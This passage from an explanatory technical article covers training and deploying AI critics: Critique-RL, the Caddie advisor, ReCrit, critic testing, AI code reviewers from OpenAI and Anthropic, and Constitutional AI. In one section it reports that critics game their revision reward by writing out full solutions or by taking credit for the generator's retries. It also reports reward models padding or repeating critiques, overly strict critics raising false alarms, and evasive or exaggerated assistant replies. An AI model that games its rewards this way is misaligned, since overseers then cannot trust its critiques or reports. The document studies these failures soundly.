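| Critique-RL | 58.40 (85.20) | 87.72 (90.43) | 65.75 (78.09) |

Critique-RL improved on the generator's first answers by an average of 9.02 points, compared with 5.13 for CTRL. On two benchmarks outside the training data, Critique-RL's average gain was 5.70 points.

The separate first stage accounts for only part of the improvement over CTRL. With the 3-billion-parameter models, CTRL reached 46.1% on MATH. Skipping the first stage but rewarding verdicts in the second gave 47.6%, and the full method gave 48.6%.

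Xi and colleagues also compared training a critic with training the generator. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter generator reached 49.78% with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) and 56.52% with SCoRe, the self-correction method described earlier. A generator without RL training reached 58.40% when paired with the critic. Taking a majority vote over three answers from the RL-trained generator uses as many model calls as critique and revision, but it reached only 52.39%.

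### Advising an agent that stays fixed

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searches, and reading the results. Advice is most useful to an agent before it finishes the task. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic called Caddie to give advice during the task, without changing the agent's weights.

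In training, the agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that step once with each piece of advice, which receives the reward for the task as finished in that run. As in CTRL, training compares the rewards within the group. This method needs no example critiques or separate stage for verdicts, but it requires restoring the task to the same intermediate state 16 times, which is difficult if the agent has changed files or used outside services.

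At deployment, the agent decides when to ask the critic, Caddie, for advice, up to three times per task. On MuSiQue, where the agent must search supplied passages and combine several facts, Caddie's advice raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 21.56% to 46.88%. Advice from Kimi K3, a far stronger model with no training as a critic, raised it to only 29.13%. On ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks, Caddie's advice raised success from 23.79% to 49.72%.

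The critic also helped agents that it had not trained with. Kimi K3's success rate on MuSiQue rose from 38.56% to 51.00% with advice from the small critic, but fell to 30.19% when another copy of Kimi K3 gave the advice. The critic helped less reliably on new kinds of task. For a 27-billion-parameter agent answering hard questions through web search, one version of the critic lowered the success rate from 48.83% to 44.53%, and another raised it by about one percentage point.

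Training the agent as well as the critic can give better results than leaving the agent unchanged, though it is less convenient. When Polezhaev and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the 4-billion-parameter agent itself, its success rate on MuSiQue reached 49.69% without any advice, slightly higher than the original agent's rate with the critic. A new critic trained with the improved agent then raised the rate to 63.56%. The old critic raised it to only 51.69%, probably because the improved agent no longer made the mistakes that the old critic had been trained to correct.

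### Earning the reward without finding the flaw

A critic trained with a revision reward can score well by solving the task itself and giving the generator the solution to copy. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on step-by-step mathematics and found that, after a few hundred training steps, it increasingly supplied solutions that the generator could follow directly.

The reward favours critiques that write out the full solution. Suppose a general hint leads the generator to the right answer 70% of the time, while a complete and correct solution, faithfully copied, works every time. Over many revisions, the hint gets an average reward of 0.7 and the solution gets 1. The solution's advantage is then higher by (1 − 0.7)/σ, so training makes solutions more common. No critique can get a reward above 1, so writing out the solution is an optimal strategy for a critic that can solve the task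 in one go. The system may well answer more questions correctly, but the critic has learned to solve problems rather than to find errors, and it may not be able to help with a problem it cannot solve.

A critic can also get credit for gains that come from the generator's own second attempt. This appears to have happened in Critique-RL's results on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. The generator, a small reasoning model, first solved 21.63% of the problems. A critic trained with revision reward alone gave the correct verdict on 21.25%, about what it would score by approving every answer, yet accuracy after revision still rose to 29.00%. The two-stage critic gave the correct verdict on 51.13% of problems, but accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.38%. Most of the gain probably came from letting the generator try again. A 72-billion-parameter generator gained only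 0.13 points with a critic that judged about as poorly.

As a precaution, Polezhaev and colleagues recommend training on tasks that require further searches or actions, so that the critic cannot complete them itself. They also prompt the critic not to answer the question. Even so, in one of their examples the agent had already found the title it was looking for, and the critic's advice to return that title as the final answer was good but also revealed the answer.

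A filter can remove some leaks. In one experiment, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* discards any reported error whose explanation contains the reference answer, unless the student's solution already contained it. This filter would miss a critique that works through every step and stops just before the result.

Another approach is to assess the critique as well as the revision. Jin and colleagues added their relevance check because a correct revision can follow a vague critique that did not contribute to the improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar check into the reward for writing tasks that have no answer key. A judge model reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether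 the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10. On WritingBench, which scores writing out of 100, revisions guided by the resulting critic gained 2.78 points over the first drafts. The gain was 2.11 points with a critic rewarded only for better revisions, and 1.90 with one rewarded only for critiques that looked good.

This reward gives no credit for a critique that the generator ignored, but it might not prevent a critic from dictating the new text, because a dictated passage can address a real weakness and the generator can follow it exactly.

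Rewarding the critique itself also creates loopholes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the reward was recall, the share of human points that the model also made, the model wrote far too many critiques and its benchmark results fell. When the reward also counted precision, the model began repeating identical critiques as training continued, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

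### Training the model that responds

A correct critique does not improve an answer if the generator cannot act on it. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing one model at a time. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions from a fixed generator were on average hardly better. When the critique was fixed instead, larger generators followed it more closely and improved their drafts more. Researchers who freeze the generator while training a critic may therefore need to prepare the generator first. For Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned their main generators on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions before training the critic.

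A generator also needs to know when to reject criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained this directly with multiple-choice science questions. The model answers a question, receives a comment, and answers again. The comment comes from a fixed set of templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval, and it contains no information about any error. The researchers choose the comment at random, so its tone tells the model nothing about whether the answer is right. The reward depends on both answers:

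| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Correcting a wrong first answer adds 1.1 to the reward compared with leaving it wrong, while keeping a right one adds 1.6 compared with replacing it with a wrong one. Suppose the model assigns probability p to its first answer being right, and has an alternative that is right whenever the first answer is wrong. Changing the answer raises the expected reward only if 1.1(1 − p) > 1.6p, or p is below about 41%. A reward for the final answer alone would put the threshold at 50%, so these weights favour keeping an answer when the model is unsure.

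The training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's second answer, given after the comment, from 38.15% to 51.49%, averaged over three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science. Critique-GRPO, which trains on critique-guided revisions but does not reward the change between answers, reached 41.71%. The improvement came entirely from the second answer, since the trained model's first answers were slightly less accurate than the original model's.

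The trained model repaired about 19% of all questions, compared with 0.3% before training. It also spoiled 5.5%, up from 1.4%, even though the reward penalises this most heavily. Results for the 9-billion-parameter model suggest that the damage came mainly from a second model, which reads the candidate answers and chooses the final one. Training alone raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.40% to 53.00% and reduced the share of spoiled questions from 2.68% to 1.68%. When Xu and colleagues added the second model, accuracy rose to 55.59%, but the spoiled share rose to 4.58%. The second model may also account for part of the smaller model's lead over Critique-GRPO.

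Rewarding only the final answer left the 9-billion-parameter model at 45.03%, no better than before training. How the reward treats the change between answers clearly matters, but because the comments contained no diagnosis, ReCrit does not test whether a model can learn to use a specific critique better. Testing that requires training the generator on real critiques, and some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, alternate between training the generator and training the critic.

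### Testing a critic before use

Detection is the simplest ability to test. The developer collects right and wrong answers from the generator that the critic will serve, has the critic judge each one, and compares its judgments with the ground truth. The developer should report results separately for right and wrong answers, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. On TheoremQA, where the generator was wrong on 78% of problems, a critic that rejected every answer would have been 78% accurate, compared with 51% for the two-stage critic, but it would not have helped the generator tell which answers to keep.

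Localisation tests whether the critic finds where an error occurs. *DeepCritic* (2025) has the critic judge each step of a mathematical solution and return −1 if it finds every step correct. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models were worse at locating errors in students' solutions than at solving the problems, even when they could see a correct solution. They did better when they saw a corrected version of the student's own work, which is easier to compare line by line. For longer documents, *FLAWS* (2025) provides 713 pairs of a scientific paper and a planted error that invalidates one of its main claims. Planted errors make it easy to grade the critic because their locations are known, but CriticGPT's different results on planted and natural bugs suggest also testing on the generator's real mistakes.

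A critic that detects errors well may still give poor advice. CTRL's fine-tuning stage raised the critic's detection score (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 61.19 to 68.55, but the generator solved no more problems than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then raised the detection score only to 69.10, while the share of problems solved rose from 8.36% to 11.76%. A critic's helpfulness therefore needs to be tested separately, with the generator that will receive its critiques. The benchmark RealCritic, which Lee and colleagues describe, scores a critique by its effect on the revised answer.

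The test should also control for the benefit of a second attempt. Kim and colleagues had the same generator revise the same drafts under four conditions. Scores rose by 0.97 points without a critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique written for a different draft, and 2.78 with a critique written for the draft being revised. About 1.8 points of the gain therefore depended on feedback specific to the draft. These controls don't show whether a critique diagnosed the problem or supplied the answer, so someone also has to read a sample of the critiques that worked.

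A test set of planted errors cannot measure false alarms, so the developer also gives the critic answers known to be right and counts how many it objects to. The developer then passes these objections to the generator and counts how many right answers it changes to wrong ones. The share of right answers in the test set also affects how precise the critic appears. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the generator is right half the time, 89% of the critic's objections are justified. If the generator is right 90% of the time, only 47% are. A critic that looks precise on a balanced test set may therefore raise mostly false alarms when it checks a strong generator.

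## Running a critic at deployment

A deployed critic works without reference answers, on outputs that someone is waiting to use. Its developer has to decide what input it gets, who acts on its findings, how many times it runs, and how high its confidence must be before it reports anything. Most of the evidence comes from code review, where colleagues examine each pull request, a set of proposed changes, before someone merges it into the shared program.

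### What the critic sees

Showing the critic only the output takes the least compute. In code review, the output is the diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Trębacz and colleagues had people grade AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. When it could read all of the project's files and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved it further.

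*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example of a problem that the diff doesn't show. A one-line clean-up renames an internal notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but a second product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. To catch this, the critic has to find the second product, or someone has to put a rule against renaming the notification where the critic will read it.

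OpenAI's reviewer, Codex, reads such rules from a file in the repository. On test changes that broke known rules, it reported 98% of the required findings when it had the rules and 58.3% when it did not. The test measures how well the reviewer applies rules it already has, so it provides little evidence about how well it finds bugs that nobody anticipated. Broad rules also produced noise. Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones, each describing a safe change.

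Giving a critic more material can also make it worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that approve or reject another model's work, and varied how detailed a record they saw of how that work was done. The critics caught nearly all the errors at every level of detail. But with more detailed records they rejected correct work more often, by 21 percentage points overall, although some models did not change. The errors in this test were plainly visible, so a detailed record might still help with hidden ones. For ordinary review, it is probably safer to give the critic the files and the means to run tests, and to leave out the generator's account of how it worked.

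### Who acts on the critique

When a person acts on the critique, they can discard bad findings, but this takes time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers about AI comments on the pull requests they review. Of about 1,200 who answered, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, and 57% said they use them to understand the change.

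When the generator acts on a critique, the result depends on how readily it changes its answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied a pipeline in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises rejected answers. A model reviewing its own answers detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but improved accuracy. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other family's reviewer.

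Self-review did little damage only because the generator rarely changed its answers in response. Of 18 right answers that the self-reviewer rejected, the generator changed three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 this way, accuracy would have fallen below the level without any review. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer who switches to a generator that follows critiques more often should measure the break rate again, even if the critic stays the same.

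Some companies divide the work between agents and people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) adds two agents to its code reviewer. One fixes problems that reviewers report and comments after each fix on what it changed and how to undo it. The other approves changes under a policy the team writes, which can reserve sensitive code for named people. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page advises teams to have the approving agent post its decisions without approving anything at first, and to enforce those decisions only once they match the human reviewers'.

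A critic can also have a veto. According to a report by Long Yue (龙玥) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Thibault Sottiaux, who heads Codex, said in a podcast interview that every pull request at OpenAI must pass an automatic AI security check and that a flagged problem blocks the merge. A veto makes sense where a missed flaw would do far more harm than a delay. But it also means that the author has to deal with each false alarm, which they could skip if it were only a comment.

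### How many rounds, and when to stop

The accounting rule for a single round can also be applied to repeated rounds. If the fix rate f and the break rate b stay the same in every round, accuracy moves towards the break-even accuracy, f/(f + b), and each round closes a fraction f + b of the remaining gap. With the rates from the earlier example, 30% and 10%, a generator that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66%, 69.6% and 71.8% over four rounds, and never passes 75%. A generator that starts at 90% falls towards 75%.

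Each round costs about the same but gains less than the one before. Suppose a round costs one cent per question and each extra right answer is worth 20 cents. The second round gains 6 percentage points, worth 1.2 cents per question, but the third gains only 3.6 points, worth 0.72 cents, which is less than it costs. In practice the gains probably shrink faster than this, because early rounds fix the easiest errors.

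The usual alternative is to stop when the critic has no more objections. But if the critic always finds something to object to, the loop never stops. And if the loop ends at the first approval, a wrong answer gets several chances to be approved. A critic that approves 20% of wrong answers has a 67% chance of approving at least once in five independent checks if the answer stays wrong throughout.

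Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation gives administrators three settings for pull requests: review once when the request opens, review after every push (each time the author uploads new changes), or review only when someone asks. It also suggests a stopping rule in which the critic reports only important problems after the first review, so that a one-line fix does not reach "round seven on style alone". The critic can still report a bug that the latest revision introduced.

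### How sure the critic must be

A finding takes time to check even when it is right. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to post the findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Apart from the time spent checking it, a false alarm does harm by prompting needless changes and by reducing trust in the critic, which leads people to ignore later comments.

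Write P for the probability that the finding is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of verification and F for the cost of a false alarm. Posting is worthwhile when PS − V − (1 − P)F is above zero, which gives

P > (V + F)/(S + F)

The table applies this to invented costs, in minutes of a developer's time.

| Finding | S | V | F | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 120 | 5 | 15 | 15% |
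| Serious bug, readers weary of false alarms | 120 | 5 | 60 | 36% |
| Minor bug | 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| Style remark | 4 | 5 | 15 | never |

At 50% confidence, a critic should therefore report the serious bug, which has an expected gain of 47.5 minutes, but not the minor one, which has an expected loss of 7.5 minutes. The style remark is not worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because reading it takes more time than it saves. No single confidence threshold suits all findings, so the critic has to estimate severity as well as probability.

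The second row shows the effect of past false alarms. They make readers less patient, which raises F, so the critic must withhold serious findings that it could have reported before.

The threshold also depends on who acts on the findings. If an agent can check and fix minor bugs with negligible effort, V is close to zero and the break-even for the minor bug falls from 80% to 60%. It falls further if the agent recognises and ignores most false alarms. The rule assumes that the critic's confidence is accurate. If only half of the findings it rates at 80% are correct, posting the minor ones will waste time on average.

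Developers can't set P directly in Codex, but they can use written guidelines to instruct it to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. For the default, Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, although they prefer the opposite for checks used in training.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written requests. If each Codex request that received comments had received only one, review would have changed about one in six of all the Codex requests.

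These percentages measure precision only roughly, because an author may ignore a correct comment that isn't worth the effort, or accept a wrong one because complying is easier than arguing. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on model-written code, or that people who delegate the writing respond differently to comments. Trębacz and colleagues regard the two rates as similar, and take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on code written by its own underlying model.

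Their experiment on review budget gives more reason for concern. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens (pieces of text) a new reviewer could use to look for them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Checking is easier than solving here because a reviewer needs to find only one thing that fails. More tokens mostly improved the reviewer's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and reduced false alarms.

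On model-written code, however, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems, and its recall fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that such code may be harder to verify. One likely reason is that the generator and the reviewer are the same model, so the easy mistakes are already gone, as with reasoning models that check themselves. A team that sets its review budget by testing on human-written code would set it too low for the code its agents write. The test includes only problems that someone had already found and gives no credit for new ones.

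OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a separate test on real failures. Datadog, a software company, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. Human reviewers had approved all of these changes, so anything Codex caught added to what they had found. However, the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which made a relevant comment easier to recognise than it would have been at the time.

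According to Srikanth, the number of weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI has since separated security review from general review, according to its guide *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a slower and more expensive design. Several agents read a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves, and the system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts them. The parallel search raises recall, and the verification step removes some of the false alarms it produces.

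Anthropic had run the system on nearly all its own pull requests for months. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Of requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 problems each. Of those that changed fewer than 50 lines, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25.

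That last figure probably underestimates the error rate, because an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can move on without marking it. It also can't be compared with the 53% of Codex comments that lead to changes, since a correct finding may not be worth acting on. The rise in coverage means that more changes received comments, but by itself it doesn't show how many bugs reached users.

Anthropic's newer figures come closer to that. Between June and September 2026, the team that builds its coding tool more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later reverted (withdrew after merging) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The comparison is also between two periods, and the models and the rest of the review process may have changed between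 them.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* describes outside reaction as mostly positive, but some developers doubted that the price and the 20-minute wait would suit teams with many changes. One commenter objected that Claude was reviewing code that Claude had written. The evidence on self-review partly supports that objection, since parallel agents built on one model and the step that verifies their findings may all share that model's blind spots.

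### Microsoft's Researcher with Critique

Microsoft's Researcher writes long reports from web pages and a user's work documents. In its Critique option, launched in March 2026, a GPT model from OpenAI plans the research and writes a draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's support page. Claude checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the request, and whether each key claim has a citation. It then writes the improved report itself.

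This differs from the usual critique-revision loop because the generator never receives the critique and so cannot reject it. No information is lost between finding a problem and fixing it, but a mistaken objection directly alters the final text.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with a critic scored 7.0 points higher (standard error 1.90) than Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. GPT-5.2 graded the reports against a list of criteria for each task. Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the original DRACO paper, is a different company's product and differs from Researcher in much more than the critic.

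Microsoft also tested Researcher without the second model. Compared with that version, Critique raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. These smaller figures are the better estimate of what the second pass adds, although Microsoft gives no overall score for this comparison.

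Even these results do not isolate the effect of criticism, because the version with Critique made an extra pass and used an extra model. A fairer control would have had GPT revise its own draft, or had Claude rewrite it without instructions to look for faults. Microsoft's support page still lists Critique as available only to customers in its early-access programme.

### Nitpicking

A critic told to find problems will usually find some, and small problems are easiest to find. Signs that it is reporting too many small problems are a growing number of comments per change and a falling share that authors act on. According to research summarised in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI reviewers can add comments without shortening the review, and authors are more likely to act on comments that include a concrete code suggestion.

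Anthropic's documentation suggests limiting minor remarks to five per review, with a count of the rest, and skipping anything that an automatic formatting check already covers. It also suggests requiring any claim about how the code behaves to cite the line that shows it, because guesses based on a function's name are often wrong.

Another remedy is to use the second pass to revise the critique instead of the output. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) did this for reviews of scientific papers. Its system starts from a draft review that raises as many concerns as possible, about 17 per paper, and then revises the list. The revised reviews contained 4.7 fewer concerns per paper, and the rate of major unjustified criticism fell by 7.4 percentage points. Coverage of real issues fell by 0.3 points, a difference consistent with no change.

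### Rising cost

Review costs grow with the number of changes and the number of reviews per change, and coding agents tend to increase both. At $20 a review, a team with 1,000 pull requests a month pays $20,000 if the critic reviews each one once. If each pull request gets five pushes and the critic reviews every push, the team pays $100,000.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports that administrators can cap monthly spending on Anthropic's reviewer and choose among three levels of review depth. A cheaper review is most tempting when agents produce a lot of code, but OpenAI's budget experiment suggests that low-budget reviews miss the most problems in agent-written code.

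A cap can also leave changes unreviewed. When a team reaches its cap, Anthropic's reviewer skips the review and posts a comment saying so. If a review fails or times out, the reviewer does not retry, and the change can still go ahead. A change with no findings may therefore not have been reviewed, so a team that relies on the critic needs to count completed reviews as well as comments.

### Trusting a clean review too much

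Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may treat a review without findings as a guarantee. They do not measure how often this happens, but a simple calculation shows its possible effect. Suppose that people alone catch a share h of bugs, the critic catches a share r, and developers fix everything that either reports. Without the critic, a share 1 − h of bugs gets through. With the critic, this share falls to (1 − r)(1 − h) if people read as carefully as before and the two miss bugs independently. If people stop reading whenever the critic finds nothing, this share is 1 − r.

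If people catch half of all bugs, 50 in 100 get through. Adding a critic that catches 60% lowers that to 20 if people keep reading the code, and to 40 if they stop reading whenever the critic finds nothing. A critic that catches 40% lowers it to 30 if they keep reading but raises it to 60 if they stop. Relying completely on a clean review lets more bugs through whenever the critic catches fewer than the people it replaces.

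People now seem to examine each line of code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with traces of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes.

That decline does not show that people trust AI reviewers, because a similar one would occur, with or without an AI critic, if reviewers had the same amount of time and almost three times as much code to review. Over roughly the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%, to 2.8 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.36 or 0.46 gives 1.0 to 1.3, so the number of human comments per contributor may hardly have changed. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average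 rate.

Although 89% of surveyed developers say they check AI comments, this doesn't show whether they over-rely on the critic, because over-reliance happens when the critic reports nothing and there is no comment to check. Researchers could test for over-reliance directly by planting bugs that the critic is known to miss, showing some reviewers an AI review that reports no problems and others no AI review, and comparing how many bugs each group finds.

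### Leniency after repair work

Many pipelines have the same model check an output, repair it, and then check the next one in the same conversation. In August 2026, *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri) tested whether the earlier repair changes the later check. Three open-weight models judged mathematical solutions in which human annotators had labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Before some checks, the conversation contained an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then answered a request to repair it. In the control condition, it contained an equally long exchange about an unrelated task.

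All three models raised fewer false alarms after the repair exchange than in the control condition, under all five wordings of the instructions. The reduction ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The table shows percentages for the main wording, comparing checks after a repair exchange with checks in an empty conversation.

| Model | False alarms, empty | False alarms, after repair | Errors detected, empty | Errors detected, after repair |
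|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5 | 15.7 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2 | 19.7 | 90.1 | 88.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1 | 62.6 | 96.9 | 95.7 |

The models objected less often to both correct and incorrect solutions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no detectable improvement in the models' ability to tell the two apart, although their test would have missed a small one. Greater leniency helped here because the models had been far too strict. Of 50 false alarms from Ministral that the researchers read by hand, 41 were plainly wrong.

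Whether leniency helps elsewhere depends on the proportion of answers that are right and on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If the second model in the table judges a generator that is right 90% of the time, the shift avoids about 3.2 false alarms per 100 answers and misses 0.16 more errors. That is worthwhile unless a missed error is at least about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the generator is right half the time, the shift stops being worthwhile once a missed error is only about twice as harmful. When the two Qwen models could reason at length before judging, their initial false-alarm rate was only about 6%. The repair exchange still cut that rate by almost a fifth, but accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions no longer improved.

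The effect does not seem to come from the model favouring its own work. The solution under review was always a new one, and labelling the earlier repair as another model's work made no detectable difference. The effect is also not universal. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because their judgements barely responded to changes in the instructions, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after a repair exchange.

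This kind of leniency is hard to notice because the critic makes fewer comments and a larger share of them are correct, so a team that tracks only the comments will think the critic has improved. Starting each review in a new conversation prevents the critic from seeing the earlier repair. To catch other shifts in the critic's behavior, a team can keep a fixed set of outputs, some right and some wrong, and run them through the whole pipeline whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the order of the steps.

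## Training a model on answers revised after critique

If a generator answers better after reading a critique, fine-tuning on its revisions can teach it to give the better answer straight away. The developer keeps the revisions that pass some check and pairs each one with its task. Fine-tuning then raises the sum of

log G(y′ | x)

over the kept revisions, so the model becomes more likely to write y′ when it sees only x.

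The model learns what good answers to such tasks look like. It does not learn to find errors or to use a critique, because the examples show neither. It also learns nothing from a task on which every revision fails. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, critiques added correct solutions for about 16% of the training questions, but another 13% still had no correct solution.

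The harm a bad critique can do depends on how well the developer can check the revised answers. In the earlier worked example, revision lowered a strong generator's accuracy from 90% to 84%. If the developer has an answer key, they can discard the wrong 16% and train only on correct answers, so a high break rate wastes compute but adds no wrong answers to the training set. Without a key, they train on a set that is less accurate than the generator's first answers.

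The basic procedure is not very strong, even with an answer key to select correct revisions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own correct first answers, which raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 53.23% to 54.84%. Fine-tuning on correct revisions instead raised it to 59.45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on first answers gave 34.27% and fine-tuning on revisions gave 35.21%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no critic, reached 64.46% with Qwen3-8B and 42.66% with Qwen2.5-7B.

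### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, the best-known use of the procedure, works without an answer key. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why. Their earlier assistant, trained on human ratings, often gave evasive replies because the raters had rewarded evasion. The new method replaces human labels for harmfulness with a short list of principles, the "constitution", which people write and a model applies.

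The work starts with an assistant that has been trained only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The same model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then receives another instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and its revision advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

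Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they put worked examples in the prompt. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, with no step to discard bad ones. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on two ordinary replies to each of 135,296 harmless prompts.

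The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. A preference model, which predicts how people would rate a reply, gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared the trained models in conversation and judged the model trained on revisions to be less harmful than the assistant trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than an assistant trained on human harmlessness ratings. They also judged it less helpful than both.

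The next stage trains on preferences, using RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them according to one of 16 other principles. Bai and colleagues record the probability that the feedback model assigns to each reply, because this worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses, its probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. In that case, the researchers limit them to between 40% and 60%, because the trained assistant otherwise gave more extreme responses.

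"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" trains a preference model on 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the one trained on human ratings and about as helpful, and it was almost never evasive. Part of its advantage probably comes from a change in the instructions. The researchers told these crowdworkers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to one that was evasive. The older assistant was trained on ratings collected without that instruction.

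Too much of this training also made models exaggerate the behavior that the preference model scored highly. They responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Whether the critiques were needed

Bai and colleagues also tested a version without critiques, in which the model went directly from its first reply to a revision. They used the same preference model to score both kinds of revision for harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for small models, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers also read critiques from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies.

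The likely reason is that the revision instruction already contains most of what the critique would add. The instruction is to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and a large model can recognise such content while it rewrites. A small model may benefit from dividing the work into critique and revision. An instruction to correct any errors in a mathematical solution is much less informative, because it doesn't show where the errors are. The result also fits the objection by Kamoi and colleagues that the first prompt didn't include an instruction to avoid harm, so much of the improvement may come from adding one.

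The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their own test weakens that argument, because if the revision is equally good without the critique, the critique may not describe why the model changed its reply. An inaccurate critique would mislead anyone who reads it to learn why.

The test compares scores only for revisions, not for models trained on them, and the preference model is less reliable at high scores. The test also covers only critiques that a model wrote about its own replies without being trained as a critic.

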